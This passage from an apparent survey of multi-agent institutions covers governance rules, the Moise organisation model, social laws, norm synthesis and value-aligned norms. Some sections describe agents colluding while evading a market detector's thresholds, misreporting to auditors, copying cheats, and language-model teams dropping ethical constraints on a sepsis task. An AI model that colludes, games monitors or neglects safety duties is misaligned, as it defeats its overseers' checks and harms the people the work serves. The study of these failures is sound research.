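Other experiments vary the rules while keeping the model the same. In Chen (2026), *Institutional Red-Teaming*, three agents hold a total of 12 units and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. After a failed round, a rule determines which agent, if any, is eliminated. If the agents are still short of the target at the end, all who remain are eliminated. Suppose they hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. If the rule eliminates the poorest, the two richer agents can contribute nothing until the poorest is gone, then reach the target themselves.

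Over 33,924 games with seven models, changing only this rule shifted the average share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was safest for Gemini 3 Pro but most harmful for four others.

Chen also separated the effect of a rule's wording from the effect of the rule itself. When GPT-5.1 agents played a single round and knew that the poorest would be eliminated, the group lost a poorest agent in 81% of games. When the instructions left out who would be eliminated but the rule stayed the same, the figure fell to 22%. Over three rounds it rose to 65%, as agents worked out the rule from what happened. An enforced rule can therefore do harm just because agents know it.

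S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had agents run simulated governments with different divisions of power. When the agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, another model judged that a governance failure occurred in 87.5% of runs under the most failure-prone structure and 30% under the least. The researchers conclude that structure matters more than the model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. But across all the results, the choice of model mattered at least as much. Under the structure that did best for GPT-5 Mini, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for three Qwen models. Model choice also mattered at least as much in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026), where task success averaged 64.4% across different forms of organisation with one model and 23.5% with another.

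In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) instead kept the institution and replaced the agents. In their simulated settlement, software compares every attempted action with the state of the world and rejects invalid ones. When they gave the agents false information, those that trusted it made 5,455 invalid attempts, and the software rejected them all. They also replaced the original agents with a language model, which claimed to have completed 2,581 duties. All the claims were true, so this trial did not test the check on false ones. Regimentation can thus guarantee some results whatever the agents are like, although Marsden and colleagues did not test an agent that tried to bypass the software.

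### Violations the enforcer can't see

Detection was easy in the Cournot market because every quantity was public and accurate. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) varied how easily an auditor could recognise a false report. In a simulation of simple programs, some of which gained by misreporting, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits could not tell true reports from false ones, none of the four levels of sanction improved accuracy. When Han put Llama and Mistral models in the same position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment could not measure deterrence in language models.

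Agents may also learn to satisfy the detector without competing. In the Cournot market, suppose each firm makes 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. Total output is the same as under market division, so both prices are again 70 dollars, and each firm earns 1,580 dollars instead of the competitive 1,444. Yet specialisation and concentration are slightly below their competitive levels, so the run would score tier 0. The Oracle also checks for sudden joint changes in output, but the firms could avoid these by cutting production gradually. Without sending messages, they would find this harder to arrange than market division. Still, a lower tier doesn't prove that buyers paid less. Total profits were 16% lower under the governance graph than in ungoverned markets, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines.

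Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real competition. They propose testing the graph against deliberate evasion, with three or more firms that can message each other. Because each version of the rules is a public file and the log records every sanction, they expect to be able to trace a failure to a particular rule and change it.

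Established collusion may be harder to break. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that the Cournot experiment and similar studies intervened while collusion was still forming. In the Cournot runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, before the firms had much time to settle into a pattern.

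## Roles, groups and other models of agent organisations

Norms can be enough for agents that only need to avoid interfering with each other. Agents that take on a job together also have to settle who does each part, who gives instructions, and what happens when a member leaves. Suppose three firms agree to supply a kitchen. Arbor builds the cabinets, Bolt delivers them and Crest fits them. A rule against late delivery doesn't specify who clears the room beforehand, or whom Bolt should tell if its lorry breaks down. Researchers use the term "virtual organisation" for a temporary alliance like this, in which independent firms or their agents act as one supplier.

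In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, a chapter of Ossowski's handbook, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues distinguish institutions, which concern what can be done, from organisations, which concern who does it. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurred in practice, because people use the same name for a set of rules and for the firm that runs them.

### The Moise model

Earlier models of organisations mostly described either a team's roles or its plans. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, argued that a team needs both. Without roles, agents have no guidance when none of their plans can work. Agents that have only roles must invent a plan every time and lose it afterwards. Their model, Moise, describes roles and plans separately and connects them with norms. The paper uses a football team as its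 example, but the model fits the kitchen alliance equally well.

The structural part defines roles, links and groups. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group. Roles can inherit from each other, so the designer can define coordinator, maker, carrier and fitter as kinds of "partner" and write any common rule once. Links determine what an agent in one role may do with an agent in another. An acquaintance link lets the first agent keep information about the second, a communication link lets it send messages, and an authority link lets it give orders. Authority includes communication, which includes acquaintance. In the kitchen team, all partners may communicate with each other, and the coordinator has authority over the others.

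The group sets how many agents may play each role and which roles one agent may combine. Two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares them compatible. Here only coordinator and maker are compatible, so Arbor can play both, but Bolt can't carry the cabinets and also coordinate the work. The group is "well formed" once every role has enough agents.

| Role | Agents | Mission | Goals in the mission |
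|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Manage (permitted) | Customer accepts the kitchen |
| Maker | 1 | Build (obligatory) | Cabinets built |
| Carrier | 1 or 2 | Carry (obligatory) | Cabinets delivered |
| Fitter | 1 | Fit (obligatory) | Room ready, cabinets fitted |

The functional part arranges the goals in a tree, called a scheme, and bundles them into missions. In the notation of the *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010), the tree and the fitter's mission look like this:

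```
<scheme id="supplyKitchen">
  <goal id="kitchenAccepted">
    <plan operator="sequence">
      <goal id="prepared">
        <plan operator="parallel">
          <goal id="cabinetsBuilt" />
          <goal id="roomReady" />
        </plan>
      </goal>
      <goal id="cabinetsDelivered" />
      <goal id="cabinetsFitted" />
    </plan>
  </goal>
  <mission id="fit" min="1" max="1">
    <goal id="roomReady" />
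    <goal id="cabinetsFitted" />
  </mission>
</scheme>
```

An agent that commits to a mission commits to all of the mission's goals, but pursues each goal only when its turn comes. Crest can prepare the room while Arbor builds, and must then wait for Bolt. A third operator, "choice", would let the team deliver by either lorry or van. No mission contains the goal "prepared", so in Moise it counts as achieved once both of its sub-goals are.

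The normative part consists of rules such as "a fitter must take the mission *fit*". An agent must commit to a mission if it plays a role that carries an obligation for that mission, its group is responsible for the scheme, and too few agents have committed so far. If the team has two carriers and the mission needs one, both are obliged to commit until one does, which frees the other.

The software that runs Moise rejects some actions, such as a second agent trying to become the fitter, but it can't ensure that Crest turns up on the day. The 2002 model leaves out how agents come to follow or break their obligations. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* later added sanctions to it.

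### Deciding whether to take a role

Before Crest's agent becomes the fitter, it has to work out whether it can carry out the necessary actions, observe whether they worked, exchange the right messages and reach the mission's goals. Some organisations have a gatekeeper agent that asks newcomers about these abilities. A newcomer can answer only if its programmer gave it a record of its abilities.

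It also has to work out whether the role is worth taking. Suppose the role pays 900 euros, the labour costs 500, and Crest would otherwise earn 300 on the same days. That leaves 100 euros. But the coordinator's authority includes changing the date, which would cost Crest 600 euros, and Crest expects this to happen one time in four. Subtracting the expected cost of 150 euros leaves an expected loss of 50. Crest should refuse unless the fee rises by more than 50 euros or the coordinator gives up the power to change the date.

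The tutorial includes a short program for an agent that takes a role only if a friend created the group. With the names changed to fit the kitchen team, and a second condition added for whether the role is worthwhile, it reads:

```
+group(kitchenTeam,Id)[owner(O)] : trusted(O) & worthwhile(fitter,Id)
  <- jmoise.adopt_role(fitter,Id).
```

When somebody creates a kitchen team, the agent adopts the role if it trusts the creator and the role is worthwhile. The programmer has to supply both tests. Hübner and colleagues also describe a much simpler agent with no goals of its own, which takes any role it can get and does whatever the organisation needs next. This design suits agents that all belong to one firm, but Crest would lose money with it.

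### Three models of institutions

The handbook chapter compares electronic institutions, which are built from scenes, with two models that give agents more freedom. In ANTE, agents create norms by signing contracts. OCeAN describes an institution in terms of commitments, powers and norms, and its extension MANET builds that institution into the environment where the agents meet.

| | What it represents | Who enforces | What agents can change while it runs |
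|---|---|---|---|
| ANTE | Contracts and the norms they create | A rule engine, with help from a trust service | They can add norms and override inherited ones by contract |
| OCeAN and MANET | Commitments, powers, permissions and obligations | The "institutional space" the agents are in | They can open new spaces from existing designs |
| Electronic institutions | Roles, scenes and permitted messages | Governors and the institution's own staff agents | Staff agents can open new scenes from a stock |

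ANTE uses the idea of default rules from contract law. The three firms' general agreement forms a context, and each kitchen order forms a smaller context inside it. For example, the general agreement determines who pays for storage unless the firms set a different rule in the order. Obligations have time windows. If Bolt must deliver between 8 and 12 and arrives at 2, ANTE records a violation of the deadline, and the consequences can depend on what the firm waiting for the cabinets wants. ANTE can also adjust its fines. Higher fines discourage violations, but they make contracts riskier to sign, so agents may sign fewer.

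OCeAN separates power from permission. Suppose Bolt's agent declares the kitchen finished before anyone has inspected it. If Bolt lacks the power to do so, the declaration is void. If Bolt has the power but not the permission, the declaration stands and Bolt has committed a violation. ANTE would ignore the declaration unless the institution had authorised Bolt to report such facts. An electronic institution would normally reject the message because the scene doesn't allow it. OCeAN's distinction is useful when other people, such as a customer who has paid the final bill, have already relied on an improper act.

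Tampitsikas, Bromuri and Schumacher, in *MANET*, object to the governors in electronic institutions. They argue that turning every piece of infrastructure into a communicating agent takes a lot of computing, and that outside agents can't inspect an institution before joining. In MANET, the space checks each event against the norms and applies the sanctions, and agents can observe the norms as objects. However, Fornara and colleagues report that an early OCeAN prototype, written in a logic for reasoning about events, slowed down badly as auctions grew. MANET uses a related logic, so removing the governors may not be enough to make an institution fast.

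None of the three can guarantee that somebody acts on a violation. ANTE depends on trusted third parties to report movements of goods, money and information. In an electronic institution, a staff agent may decide not to punish a violation, although the institution still records it.

### Changing the team while it works

A virtual organisation may start as a loose group and develop its structure later. Cuesta, Pérez-Sotelo and Ossowski describe a design in which this group, called an initiative, becomes a full organisation once it has agents to provide every service it needs. In *Patrones de adaptación para arquitecturas de software basadas en tecnologías del acuerdo* (Pérez-Sotelo, Cuesta and Ossowski, 2011), the group changes through predefined adaptation patterns until it reaches a "stable" agreement.

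In Moise, several events can show that a team needs to change. If Crest leaves, the group is no longer well formed. If Bolt's lorry breaks down, Bolt can mark the delivery goal as impossible. A plan can also have a success rate, which the system updates from experience, so a plan that worked 85% of the time may gradually prove unreliable.

The smallest remedy is to give the mission to another agent that already has the right role, such as a second carrier. The designer could also change a link, for instance by giving the fitter authority over the carrier on delivery day. Replacing a member costs more. Suppose Bolt is late for 30% of deliveries and each delay costs the team 200 euros, an average of 60 euros per delivery. A carrier that is late 10% of the time would reduce the average to 20 euros. If finding the new carrier and agreeing terms costs 500 euros, the team saves money overall only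 from the thirteenth delivery.

In Moise, an agent can't drop a role that it needs for a current mission, and nobody can delete a group that still has members. To replace Bolt, the team must first release it from its mission, but doing so in the middle of a delivery would leave nobody responsible for the cabinets. When the job is over, the team ends its missions first and deletes the group last.

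### When nobody is responsible for the whole

If the designer of the kitchen team had left the goal "customer accepts the kitchen" out of every mission, Moise would have counted that goal as achieved as soon as Crest fitted the cabinets, even if the doors didn't open. Teams of language-model agents have failed in a similar way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethical ones, partly because agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped the ethical constraints on the whole job.

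*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and for remedies. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below 1,000 dollars. No program could do both, because that budget covers treatment for only 14 patients. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, but the most viewed articles were mostly false.

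The researchers gave each task either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and the coders couldn't message each other. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

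The suspected cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act if they were alone fail to act in a group because each leaves it to the others. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. The researchers then calculated how much of each difference these three behaviours explained. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

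| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain | Share accounted for | News: gain | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 | 16% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 | 13% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 | Too small to estimate |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1% |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 | 23% |

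On the sepsis task, diffusion of responsibility accounts for most of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task it accounts for little, and none of the shares there is statistically significant. No ordinary team of Mythos Preview agents noticed any harm on the news task, yet those teams scored almost as well as a single agent. Even the sepsis figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the three behaviours. Something else may have caused both the testing and the better scores.

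The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but had almost no effect by itself on the news task. The manager wrote the specification, which set out the safety requirements, before dividing the work. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. The combination was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only about two thirds of the average gap on the news task.

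Several plausible remedies were unreliable. A group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points for Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 for Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for overall safety did not reliably close it either.

The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller with most of the other models.

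A Moise designer could specify the safety lead as a role for exactly one agent, with authority over the other coders and a mission to make sure that the whole program catches sepsis. The sepsis results support giving such a goal to one named agent instead of to everyone. They don't test Moise, because the agents' responsibilities were instructions in ordinary language and no software tracked whether each goal had an agent committed to it. Symbolic agents and language-model agents also come to neglect goals in different ways. A symbolic agent like the simple one in the tutorial pursues only the goals in its missions, so an unassigned goal is always neglected, and a designer can find the gap by reading the specification. A language-model agent may check the whole program when it works alone but stop doing so when it is given one module.

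The coders also had the same goals and ran on the same model, whereas Arbor, Bolt and Crest have different owners. In the kitchen team, the equivalent of a lead with the right to change any file would be a firm with the right to redo another firm's work. The other firms would have to agree to that before they joined, and would probably want to know who would pay for the rework.

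## Where the rules come from

In the institutions and teams described so far, somebody had already written the rules. A designer can write them before the system starts, or leave that to software that watches the agents and proposes a rule when something goes wrong. Some rules emerge as agents interact repeatedly, without anyone writing them, and in other systems the members vote on the rules.

### Laws designed in advance

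Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed social laws as a middle course between central planning and constant negotiation. A social law bans certain actions in certain situations and leaves the rest to each programmer. Suppose 100 people in a university department each program a robot to run errands around their building. A social law could ban robots from driving on the left of a corridor. Without such laws, a single programmer could plan every route, but would have to start again whenever somebody added a robot. The robots could also negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but in a busy building they might do little else.

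They worked out traffic laws for robots on a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. If the robots can't sense each other, the law makes them all follow one snaking route through every cell without stopping. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid, one that wants to reach the cell just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

Robots that can sense their neighbours can use a better law. It turns some rows and columns into one-way main roads, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and sets a fixed pattern of movement in the blocks between the roads. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n steps, plus terms that matter less as the grid grows. On the same grid, a trip of 100 steps would take about 300. Most of the extra time is a compulsory wait with the engine off, so a long trip uses little extra energy. The guarantee holds only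 if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also define social laws in general terms. A constraint is a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in any state where φ is true, and a social law is a set of constraints. The designer lists the "focal" states, in which an agent might start or want to finish. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. It therefore needs enough constraints to stop other agents from spoiling the plan, but not so many that the agent has no legal plan left.

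Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a chain of states. At each state the agent has three actions, and each works only if the law bans its opposite, so any law under which the agent can complete the chain gives a solution to the puzzle. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few small components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

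When several laws are useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (*Minimal Social Laws*, 1998) prefer the one with the fewest constraints, because it leaves agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

All these guarantees depend on every robot obeying. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some may find it irrational to follow a law. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) addressed this with a simulated evolution in which norms compete and only those that agents find it rational to follow survive. A designer also needs to know in advance what the agents can do and which states they can reach, which is rarely possible in an open system.

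### Norms built from observed collisions

The program IRON generates norms while the system runs. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, tested it on a simulated crossing of two roads. Three cars entered at every tick, which kept over 40% of the cells occupied. Each car could see one cell ahead, one to its left and one to its right. With this view, there are 216 possible norms and more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets of norms, too many to try one by one.

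IRON starts with no norms and repeats these steps at every tick:

1. It looks for collisions.
2. For each collision, it compares the scene with the tick before and creates a norm that might have prevented it, such as "stop if there is a car on your left heading right".
3. It finds every case in which a norm applied, and records whether the car obeyed and whether a collision followed.
4. It updates each norm's scores, then drops, merges or splits norms.
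5. It sends the current norms to the cars.

A norm has two scores. Effectiveness measures what happens when cars obey it, and necessity measures what happens when they don't. With the weights used in the experiment, the scores for one tick are:

- effectiveness = a₀ / (a₀ + 5a₁), where cars obeyed a₀ times without a collision and a₁ times with one
- necessity = 2v₁ / (2v₁ + v₀), where cars violated the norm v₁ times with a collision and v₀ times without one

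Suppose cars obey a norm 20 times with two collisions, and violate it ten times with four collisions. Its effectiveness is 18/28, or 0.64, and its necessity is 8/14, or 0.57. IRON combines these with the norm's earlier scores so that one bad tick isn't enough to get it dropped. It drops a norm if either score stays below about 0.2. If all the variants of a norm stay above about 0.6 on both scores, IRON replaces them with one general norm, such as that a car should stop for traffic from the left whatever is on its right. If the general norm later does badly, IRON splits it up again.

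In 100 simulations where cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, IRON always settled on a set that prevented collisions as long as cars complied. In a typical run, it created its first norm at tick 13 and its last at tick 3,215, and tried only 16 norms on the way to these four:

| A car must stop if there is | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| A car on its left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
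| A car on its left and one ahead, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| A car ahead and one on its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A car ahead going the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm requires cars to keep their distance. Violating it seldom causes a crash, so its necessity is low, but without it some crashes would remain. The average trip took 27 ticks with these norms, compared with 46 under traffic lights and 19 on an empty road. The lights let only one lane through at a time, so more efficient lights might have narrowed the gap.

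IRON reached a stable result in every run with a violation rate of up to 50%, but in no run with a rate above 80%. It still needs some violations, because it can measure whether a norm is necessary only when a car disobeys it. The 100 runs at a given violation rate typically produced about 20 different sets of norms, so the rules agents get depend partly on which cars happened to crash first.

The cars in these tests disobey at random, whereas a bakery in the flour market defaults when defaulting is profitable. IRON has no step that checks whether obeying a norm is in an agent's interest. People also have to define what counts as a conflict. A collision is easy to recognise, but the owners of an auction may disagree about whether a very low price is a conflict or a bargain.

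### Conventions that nobody writes

Agents can settle on a rule without a designer or an observer. Suppose warehouse robots often meet in narrow aisles. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and each gains 1 point. Otherwise they block each other and gain nothing. Either shared choice is a Nash equilibrium with the same payoff, so the robots can't choose between them on self-interest alone.

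Each robot counts how often it has seen others use each side, starting with one vote for its own first choice. It uses the side with more votes and doesn't change on a tie. Robots A and B start on the right, and C and D on the left.

| Meeting | Sides used | Votes afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Right, left | A 1–1, C 1–1 | None |
| B and C | Right, left | B 1–1, C 2–1 for right | C moves to the right |
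| A and B | Right, right | A 2–1, B 2–1 for right | None |
| A and D | Right, left | A 2–2, D 1–1 | None |
| B and D | Right, left | B 2–2, D 2–1 for right | D moves to the right |

After five meetings, all four robots keep right, but the order of the meetings determines the convention. If A had met D in the second meeting, A would have had two votes for left and one for right, so it would have switched, leaving three of the four robots on the left.

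A population can also get stuck with the worse option. Suppose two robots that meet each score 3 points if both keep right, which is quicker, 2 if both keep left, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the robots keeps right, a robot expects 3p points on the right and 2(1 − p) on the left, so it should keep right only if p is above 0.4. If everyone keeps left, a few robots that try the right will switch back. If more than 40% are programmed to always keep right, the rest will follow them.

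In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a similar game in groups of 24 to 200. Pairs of agents each picked a name from a list, and were rewarded if the names matched and penalized if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and did not know it belonged to a group. The groups still converged on a shared name. Some names won far more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them. Testing a single agent would therefore miss a bias that appears only when agents interact. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention, though the number needed depended on the model and the convention.

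Harmful behavior such as cheating might spread in a similar way to a harmless choice of name. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted has a reason to copy it. Even a rejected cheat might spread, because an operator who announces a sanction as a warning also shows other agents how to cheat. The agents in *NormGym* learned little from watching each other, but they had to infer a hidden rule, whereas an agent can copy a cheat directly.

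Morales and colleagues list other drawbacks of relying on emergence. The outcome is very sensitive to the starting conditions, and the agents must be willing and able to take part. For example, a bakery's agent written only to buy flour may have no procedure for adopting other agents' habits.

### Rules that members make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, where each user gains by taking more but all lose if the supply runs out. She found many communities that had avoided ruin with rules of their own, although standard theory predicted it unless the resource had a private owner or a central authority. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom reports that people in laboratory experiments took too much when they were isolated and anonymous, but took less once they could talk to each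 other.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, set out to build her findings into software. Ostrom had identified eight principles shared by institutions that lasted:

1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource.
2. The rules for taking and supplying it suit local conditions.
3. The people affected by the rules help to choose and change them.
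4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities don't challenge the members' right to run the institution.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers.

Pitt and colleagues wrote the first six in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. For the sixth, one rule gives a member under sanction the power to appeal. Another gives the agent in the role of "head" the power to uphold the appeal, which lowers the member's sanction level and its count of offences by one.

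Their simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a pool of up to 10,000 units. A member asked for 50 units on average in nine out of ten rounds, so total demand was about 4,500 units a round. The pool regained less than that during lean periods. Members could share the pool through a queue, in which those at the front got all they asked for, or through rationing. The researchers ran each set of principles 100 times for up to 500 rounds. The table shows the average amount agents took from the pool over its lifetime, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2.0 million units.

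| Principles in force | Members obey, half the outsiders poach | Half of members and outsiders take too much, and some members make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 million | Not tested |
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 million | Not tested |
| 1 to 3 | 1.99 million | 0.76 million |
| 1 to 4 | 0.41 million when monitors check 10% of members, 1.83 million when they check 1% | 1.00 million |
| 1 to 5 | Not tested | 1.54 million |
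| 1 to 6 | Not tested | 1.58 million |

With boundaries alone, every pool was empty after about 140 rounds. Adding an allocation method more than doubled the lifespan of a fifth of the pools, and letting members vote on the method saved every pool. But the members voted every round, while the outside authority they replaced had revised its choice only every 50 rounds, so the gain may have come from faster decisions rather than self-government. Testing an outside authority that decided every round would separate the two explanations.

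When members broke the rules, voting alone could no longer sustain the pools, and four fifths of them ran dry before round 140. With monitoring, most pools survived, but far more than 50 of the 100 members were expelled, because a single mistake was enough. Graduated sanctions replaced immediate expulsion with suspensions of 5, 10 and then 15 rounds. No pool ran dry, and offenders could return and behave better. Appeals kept even more members in, but a few pools failed because some deliberate offenders won their appeals and had less reason to reform.

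Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution, but their results on monitoring don't support "necessary". Each check used 50 units from the pool, so checking 10% of members used about 500 units a round. With obedient members, this emptied every pool before round 150 and cut the total from 1.99 million to 0.41 million. When half the members took too much but nobody made mistakes, the same monitoring raised the total from 0.61 million to 1.31 million. An institution therefore has to estimate how honest its members are before deciding how much to monitor them. Pitt and colleagues also assumed that monitors never make false reports, whereas the rival agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments did.

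Members of this pool could vote only on how to share it. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) lets members change other rules too. Its example is a shared resource that only one agent may use at a time, with a chair that decides whose turn it is. A member with the power to propose a change can interrupt this protocol and start a vote, called a meta-protocol. If the proposal passes, the agents carry on under the new rule. They can also start a vote on the voting rules, and another on the rules for that vote.

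Without limits on rule changes, a temporary majority could lower the votes needed for a change and then give itself the resource. Artikis therefore calculates how far a proposal would move the rules from a reference set and how it would affect the system's performance, and restricts proposals that fail these tests, which someone still has to choose. Ostrom found similar layers in human institutions, where daily rules are easy to change, the rules for making them are harder to change, and the constitution is hardest. Members can plan around the rules that are harder to change because those rules are more stable.

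### Judging norms by human values

A norm can prevent collisions or keep a pool full and still be unjust. In 2019 Sierra, Noriega and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how well a set of norms serves a value such as equality. It treats the value as a preference between states of the world. When norms N are in force, the system can follow many paths, each a series of transitions from one state to the next. A preference function Prf scores each transition from −1, if it harms the value, to +1, if it promotes the value. The alignment of the norms with value v is the average score:

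Algn(N, v) = (1 / xl) × Σ Σ Prf_v(s, s′)

Here x is the number of sampled paths, l is the number of transitions in each, and the sums run over every transition from a state s to the next state s′. A random sample is usually necessary because the system has too many paths to list.

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, use this idea to search for good norms. Their example is a society of 200 agents, ten of which try to evade tax. The society invests the taxes and fines at a 5% return and redistributes the total. Four norms with 12 adjustable numbers set the tax rates for five wealth groups, each group's share of the payout, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the fine. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets of values for these numbers, keeps the best-scoring sets, combines them and makes small random changes.

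In a small version with invented numbers, five agents have 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 euros, the tax is 20%, and the richest agent evades it. If caught, that agent pays the 18 euros it owed plus a 50% penalty, 27 euros in total. The designer measures equality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient starts at 0.32, and the preference function is how much it falls.

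If the authorities catch the evader, the fund collects 59 euros and grows to 61.95. Each agent gets an equal share, 12.39 euros. The agents end up with 20.39, 36.39, 52.39, 68.39 and 75.39 euros, and the Gini coefficient falls by 0.095 to 0.225. The other cases work in the same way.

| Who gets the fund | Evader caught | Evader not caught | Alignment if half are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.052 |
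| Only the poorest agent | 0.138 | 0.085 | 0.112 |

Giving the whole fund to the poorest agent serves equality better than sharing it equally. To measure how much each norm contributes, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a norm adds over every order in which the designer could introduce the norms. With equal sharing and no detection, alignment is 0.008. Detection adds 0.044 if it is introduced first and 0.027 if it is introduced second, an average of about 0.035. Giving the fund to the poorest adds 0.068 on average, about twice as much as detection.

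The results depend on how the designer defines a value. Suppose fairness scores +1 when the evader ends up poorer than if it had paid, and −1 when it ends up richer. With half of evaders caught, both payout rules score 0, and no tax code in the model can score higher because at most half of evaders can be caught. If the designer instead compares average outcomes, any fine larger than the tax makes evading worse than paying.

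Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, deliberately leave these definitions to the designer. They argue that a value is too abstract to compute until somebody ties it to a goal. For example, equality might mean spreading wealth in a tax system but splitting the chores in a household. They also judge norms purely by results, and in the tax example they score only the final state. That score would miss years of destitution under a tax code that eventually made agents equal.

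A search for rules can produce ones that work only because of what the model leaves out. In the tax society, agents don't work less when taxes rise, and the fund always earns 5%, so higher taxes raise average wealth. If nobody evaded tax, taking everything and sharing it equally would produce perfect equality in one step. Montes and Sierra say their model is no substitute for a real tax code.

An alternative is to specify directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, as *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* does with functions. This needs no simulated society, but whoever supplies the numbers has the difficult task of judging how each norm affects each value.

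Values can also conflict. Montes and Sierra measure how well norms chosen for one value serve the others, and search for the norms that best reconcile them. They let agents weight values differently. The outcome can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose one tax code scores 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on fairness, and another scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 0.50 to 0.45, but the second wins if the society prefers the code whose lowest score is highest. Asking agents for their weights makes the choice depend less on the designer, but an agent that cares slightly more about equality has a reason to report that it cares only about equality.

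*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes asking for reasons as well as weights. It suggests that one value might count as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or fills a gap in the other. For example, a member who had equated fairness with punishing evaders might accept that a fair system should also spare people who forgot to pay. The members can then argue about whether a value is an improvement as well as how much weight it should have, though they may still disagree about what counts as an error.

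Any agreed set of rules may need revising as the membership changes. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe a system as in equilibrium when its norms match its members' values, and want methods that detect when the two diverge. They would restore the match by refining the norms and by influencing members' values. An operator could use the second method to make unpopular rules look well aligned without changing them.

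## How agents reach agreements

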